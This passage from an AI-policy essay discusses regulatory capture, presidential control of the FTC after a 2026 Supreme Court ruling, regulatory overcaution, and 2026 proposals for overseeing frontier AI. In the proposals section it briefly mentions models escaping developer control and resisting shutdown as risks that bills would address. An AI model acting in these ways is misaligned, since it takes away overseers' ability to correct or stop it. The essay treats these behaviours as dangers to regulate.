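Suppose a lenient rule costs each of 100 million users $2 a year and earns five developers $40 million each. Each developer could sensibly spend millions defending the rule, while hardly any users would give up an afternoon to fight it. George Stigler drew on this kind of imbalance in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) to argue that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and to set lower limits where trucks competed most directly with railways. States with better roads also tended to set higher limits, so part of the pattern had an engineering explanation.

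Later writers often inferred capture simply because an industry gained from a rule. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture should explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about. They concluded that scholars had alleged capture much more often than they had shown it. They also treated capture as a matter of degree. An agency under some industry influence may still do more good than no agency, in which case the sensible response is to repair it.

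By this standard, the friendships between institute staff and AI companies create an opportunity for capture but don't prove it. The FTC's cancellation of the Rytr order helped an AI company, but the known instruction to review old orders came from the White House, so the cancellation is better evidence of political control than of capture.

Money can give an industry influence without bribery. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, cites a 2022 estimate that fees from drug companies fund 65% of the work of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA negotiates with the industry every five years over how to use the fees, and reports to the companies on whether it met its deadlines. It also meets industry far more often than it meets the public, even when "the public" includes trade associations.

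### Political control and Trump v. Slaughter

Voters elect politicians partly to steer agencies, so political control is a failure only when it pulls an agency away from the job the law gave it. *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Dan Wood and Richard Waterman, 1991) tracked several US agencies, including the FTC, from the late Carter years into the Reagan administration. Enforcement at every agency responded to politics, and new appointments had the largest effect. Appointments are at least public, unlike the American AI institute's reported informal communication with the White House.

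The law that created the FTC tried to limit this influence by letting a president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". When President Trump removed the two Democratic commissioners, he alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The trial judge ruled for her because of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court had upheld the same protection against President Roosevelt.

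On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who can answer to voters for his officials only if he can remove them. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them under about 80 statutes, and Roberts considered this work plainly executive. He added that freeing officials from the president does not make them answer to the people, and often just makes them more dependent on Congress.

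Roberts's principal–agent argument has some force. Voters can't dismiss a commissioner themselves, but a president they elect could do it for them. However, they choose a president once every four years, on dozens of issues, so they can hardly punish him for dropping one AI investigation. A second-term president cannot run again. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the president now has "far greater power than ever before", according to FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*. Slaughter said presidents could now replace watchdogs with "lapdogs".

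The practical change may be smaller than that suggests. The law firm Weil notes that the White House already had significant influence over the FTC, and that the ruling's effect depends on what future presidents do. The old protection may have mattered most because it gave the party out of power a voice in the agency. As a minority commissioner in 2024, Andrew Ferguson published objections to the Rytr order that later became the FTC's position. Without minority commissioners, the FTC has no one inside it to write a dissent like his.

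The ruling removes the usual way of making a new American AI agency independent. Congress could still create a commission with long terms and seats for both parties, but the president could dismiss its members at will. Congress also could not simply give the job to the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection from dismissal in a companion case. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the Court stated that Congress may not assign the Federal Reserve regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", and AI testing has little to do with monetary policy.

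Congress may still be able to protect some officials from removal, because the Court acknowledged that not every office Congress creates carries executive power. A board that only investigated AI incidents and published its findings would have a better chance of keeping that protection than one that licensed models, though the Court has not settled which offices qualify. Congress should also state what happens to an agency's powers if judges strike down its members' protection, because the Court left that question open for the FTC, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out. The ruling does not affect state bodies such as California's privacy agency, and it does not apply in Europe.

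### Excessive caution

An official who approves a dangerous product may face public hearings and headlines, while few people notice the harm from delaying a good one. Suppose delaying an AI model for a month would prevent $100 million of expected harm but cost the public $200 million in benefits. The agency should allow the release. But an official who expects blame for an accident and counts only a tenth of the lost benefits would weigh $20 million against $100 million and hold the model back.

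The best-known evidence comes from medicines. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked, as well as that it was safe, before they could sell it. Only proof of safety had been required before. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from about 42 a year in the period before the law to about 16 a year afterwards, a fall that his model of earlier trends did not predict. He also found little sign that the law had kept ineffective drugs off the market, and he estimated that its net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

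Other evidence weakens both halves of this finding. Before 1962, the FDA approved drugs on safety alone. Scientists later reviewed those drugs for effectiveness, and by 1984 the agency had classed 1,051 of 3,443 products as ineffective. Patients had been paying for drugs that did not work, as the theory of credence goods would predict. Regulation probably explains some of the American decline in new drugs, but not all of it. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that each dollar of research was producing fewer new drugs in Britain too, although the fall was steeper in the United States.

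From 1992 drug companies paid the FDA the fees that now worry the AI Now Institute, and the agency used the money to hire reviewers and meet deadlines. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. But Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. Much of the agency's slowness therefore seems to have come from a shortage of staff, which money could fix, but tight deadlines and reliance on industry funding both had drawbacks.

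AI justifies more caution than medicine in one respect, because a frontier model can harm people who don't use it, whereas a drug mostly harms those who take it. But developers update models far more often than drug companies change a pill, so a full review of every version would cause much more delay. An agency could limit full reviews to models with significantly greater abilities, and publish an estimate of the losses each delay causes as well as the harm it prevents.

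### Patrols and alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways to watch an agency. In a "police patrol", legislators examine a sample of the agency's work on their own initiative. With a "fire alarm", they set up rules that let affected people inspect decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and they step in when someone complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, because patrols spend time on work that nobody objects to and can still miss the decisions that hurt people.

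An AI agency can watch companies in the same two ways, and user controls can serve as its alarms. For example, if the user agrees, a feedback button could send the report and a record of what the agent did to a regulator as well as the company. Refused approval prompts are useful too. If users of one coding agent suddenly refuse twice as many requests to delete files, the latest update may have a fault. The company would see this first, so the agency would need a right to see the refusal totals.

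The same reports can also alert legislators to possible failures by the agency. If it has to publish how many complaints it receives about each company and what it does with them, a legislator can ask why 5,000 complaints about one children's chatbot led to no investigation. The people who complained would not need to know how the agency works internally.

But alarms are easy to abuse. When the US communications regulator asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. AI makes fake complaints easier to produce and more convincing. A complaint attached to the record of a real session is harder to fabricate, and an agency can count affected accounts instead of messages.

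People outside a company can't raise an alarm about a danger they can't see, so frontier models also need patrols. If an agency examined four models a year, chosen at random from those of the five leading developers, each developer could expect an examination about every 15 months. With 30 developers, each would be examined about every seven and a half years, too rarely to worry any of them. Patrols can also test whether a company's controls work. For example, inspectors could open ordinary accounts, opt out of training, and check whether the company's training data includes their chats.

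### The 2026 proposals

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the most detailed plan from a developer on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants American law to require:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
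- testing by government agencies or by outside organisations that they license
- embedded evaluators with "roughly employee-like access"
- a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI, such as a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors
- some control over how fast AI's abilities advance across the industry

Under the law Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the government could block a release, or even training inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". His main reason for a law is that one careless company can endanger everyone, however well the rest behave. He rejects a general pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, that the technology's benefits are large,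 and that companies can build it safely if they slow down.

Anthropic has also been circulating a draft bill with narrower terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state AI laws. A high threshold protects companies from political whims, but "imminent" could be hard to prove about a model that nobody has used yet. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and might not have met the threshold.

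Under the draft, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The Gujarat trial suggests this condition is not enough, because an auditor who reports bad results can still expect to lose the client.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar propose a much more powerful institution, a cabinet-level agency that would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until the agency had rules in place. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and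 companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders fears that a system smarter than people could act outside human control. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill.

This plan would give one department enormous discretion, though it does not rely on developers' goodwill. The sponsors define superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Today's best models arguably do that already, so officials would have to decide which products to outlaw. The president could dismiss the department's head at will, and its board of AI experts could only advise. An administration could use the department's powers to favor some developers over others.

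David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large developers can afford the fixed costs of testing but the many small companies that customise models cannot. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote the charge and safety advocates' warning in reply that people can download small models and strip out their guardrails. Sacks also told CBS News that safety was up to the developers and that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

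Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A $5 million evaluation takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion, and half the revenue of one earning $10 million. But Amodei's testing rules are for frontier models, and a company with $10 million in revenue can't afford to train one. The burden would fall mainly on medium-sized challengers, and a public fund could pay for their tests. A clear exemption for small custom models would remove most of the remaining burden, except on the downloadable models that the advocates worry about.

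The charge is premature by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Anthropic has tried to shape the law, but Congress has passed nothing that could have moved away from the public interest. Stigler would still tell lawmakers to look closely at any rule that a market leader drafts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set its pace, since his company was winning it. This is a better argument than Sacks's because it leads to rules that someone other than Anthropic writes.

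Either plan may have better prospects in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expects the administration to veto any regulation they pass.

### Safeguards

A duty to publish improves accountability the most for the resources it requires. *Regulation by Shaming* (Matthew Johnson, 2020) found that when the US workplace safety agency issued a press release about serious violations at one workplace, compliance at other workplaces improved as much as it would have with 210 extra inspections. Publication also lets outsiders compare the agency's findings with its decisions. A legal duty to publish would have made it harder for CAISI to stop issuing its evaluations. Some test results would help attackers, so the law could let the agency withhold them from the public but require it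 to show them to a legislative committee or an independent inspector.

An agency's funding needs protection from both politicians and industry. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, which spared it annual budget fights but did not stop Congress from cutting the maximum it can draw. A levy on frontier developers, set by law and paid into a common fund, would avoid the regular bargaining that gives drug companies leverage over the FDA. No arrangement can stop a determined legislature from cutting the money later, but changing a statute takes more effort than omitting the funding from an annual budget.

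The evidence on staff who move to industry is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US financial markets regulator who later joined law firms that defended its targets had generally been tougher, perhaps to show off their skill. A long ban on industry jobs would also make it even harder to hire engineers on a public salary. It would be more reasonable to bar staff for a year from joining a company whose models they had tested, and to pay them during that time.

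A right of appeal currently helps companies more than the public. Amazon could go to court to overturn its fine, but a user usually cannot challenge an agency that does nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The GDPR does better by letting a complainant take a data protection authority to court if it fails to handle her complaint or tells her nothing for three months. A similar right for AI complaints should cover only whether the agency considered the evidence and gave reasons, or judges would end up setting the agency's priorities.

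Since the 2024 *Loper Bright* ruling, American courts have also been free to reject an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The AI Now Institute recommends that any statute creating an AI agency expressly give it the power to interpret vague terms. That power matters more for AI than for most industries, because a law precise enough to need no interpretation would soon be out of date.

Private lawsuits can substitute for an agency that will not act. Illinois and Texas both restrict companies' use of people's faces and fingerprints, but only Illinois lets individuals sue. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million there over its photo-tagging tool. In Texas, where only the attorney general can sue, the state brought its first case in 2022, more than a decade after the law took effect, and then won $1.4 billion from the same company. Lawsuits can also expose companies to excessive damages.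 The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for scanning employees' fingerprints, and Illinois later limited how much each person could claim. An AI law could allow private suits but cap the damages, and bar terms of service that make users give up class actions.

Collective complaints suit harms that no individual can see. In Britain, approved consumer groups can file a "super-complaint", and the competition authority must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. In 2018 the charity Citizens Advice used one to show that loyal customers were paying about £4.1 billion a year more than new ones for services such as insurance and broadband, which no customer could have seen from her own bill. The financial regulator later banned the practice in home and car insurance. A similar right to complain about AI could let a children's charity combine evidence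 from hundreds of families about one chatbot.

Citizen participation is the hardest safeguard to get right. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people affected by AI should help govern it. They adapt Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of participation, which runs from manipulation to citizen control, into four tiers, and put optional surveys and feedback forms in the lowest. They also warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part but gives them no power over the result.

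A randomly chosen panel of citizens could reasonably advise the agency on how much delay the public should accept for a given reduction in risk, or how cautious a companion chatbot should be with teenagers. It would be poorly placed to judge whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. The agency should have to respond publicly to each recommendation, which would give the panel some influence without letting it overrule the law.

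### Dividing the work

The test for moving oversight identifies which harms users can manage, and the failures described above show where an agency itself needs oversight.

| Task | Users | Companies | Agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices about one's own data, files and money | Decide | Provide controls that work, and an undo function where possible | Set protective defaults and test the controls |
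| Finding faults | Report what they notice | Search their records and report incidents | Combine reports and inspect samples |
| Harm to outsiders | Avoid causing it knowingly | Prevent it, and tell victims promptly | Investigate, order changes and impose penalties |
| Dangerous abilities of frontier models | Have a say, as citizens, in how much risk is acceptable | Test models and build safeguards | Run independent tests and block a release if necessary |
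| Checking the agency | Complain, join collective complaints and vote | Appeal, with reasons that the public can read | Publish decisions and answer complaints on time |

Companies keep much of the daily work because they hold the records and can stop a model within minutes. They should also pay most of the costs, including a levy to fund the agency. But they should not decide alone whether a safeguard is good enough when its failure would harm other people.

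Lawmakers should also plan for an agency that stops working. If a future president dismisses its leaders or Congress halves its budget, users will still need protective defaults and a right to sue. The statute should therefore include both, so that they do not depend on the agency's staff or the president's goodwill.
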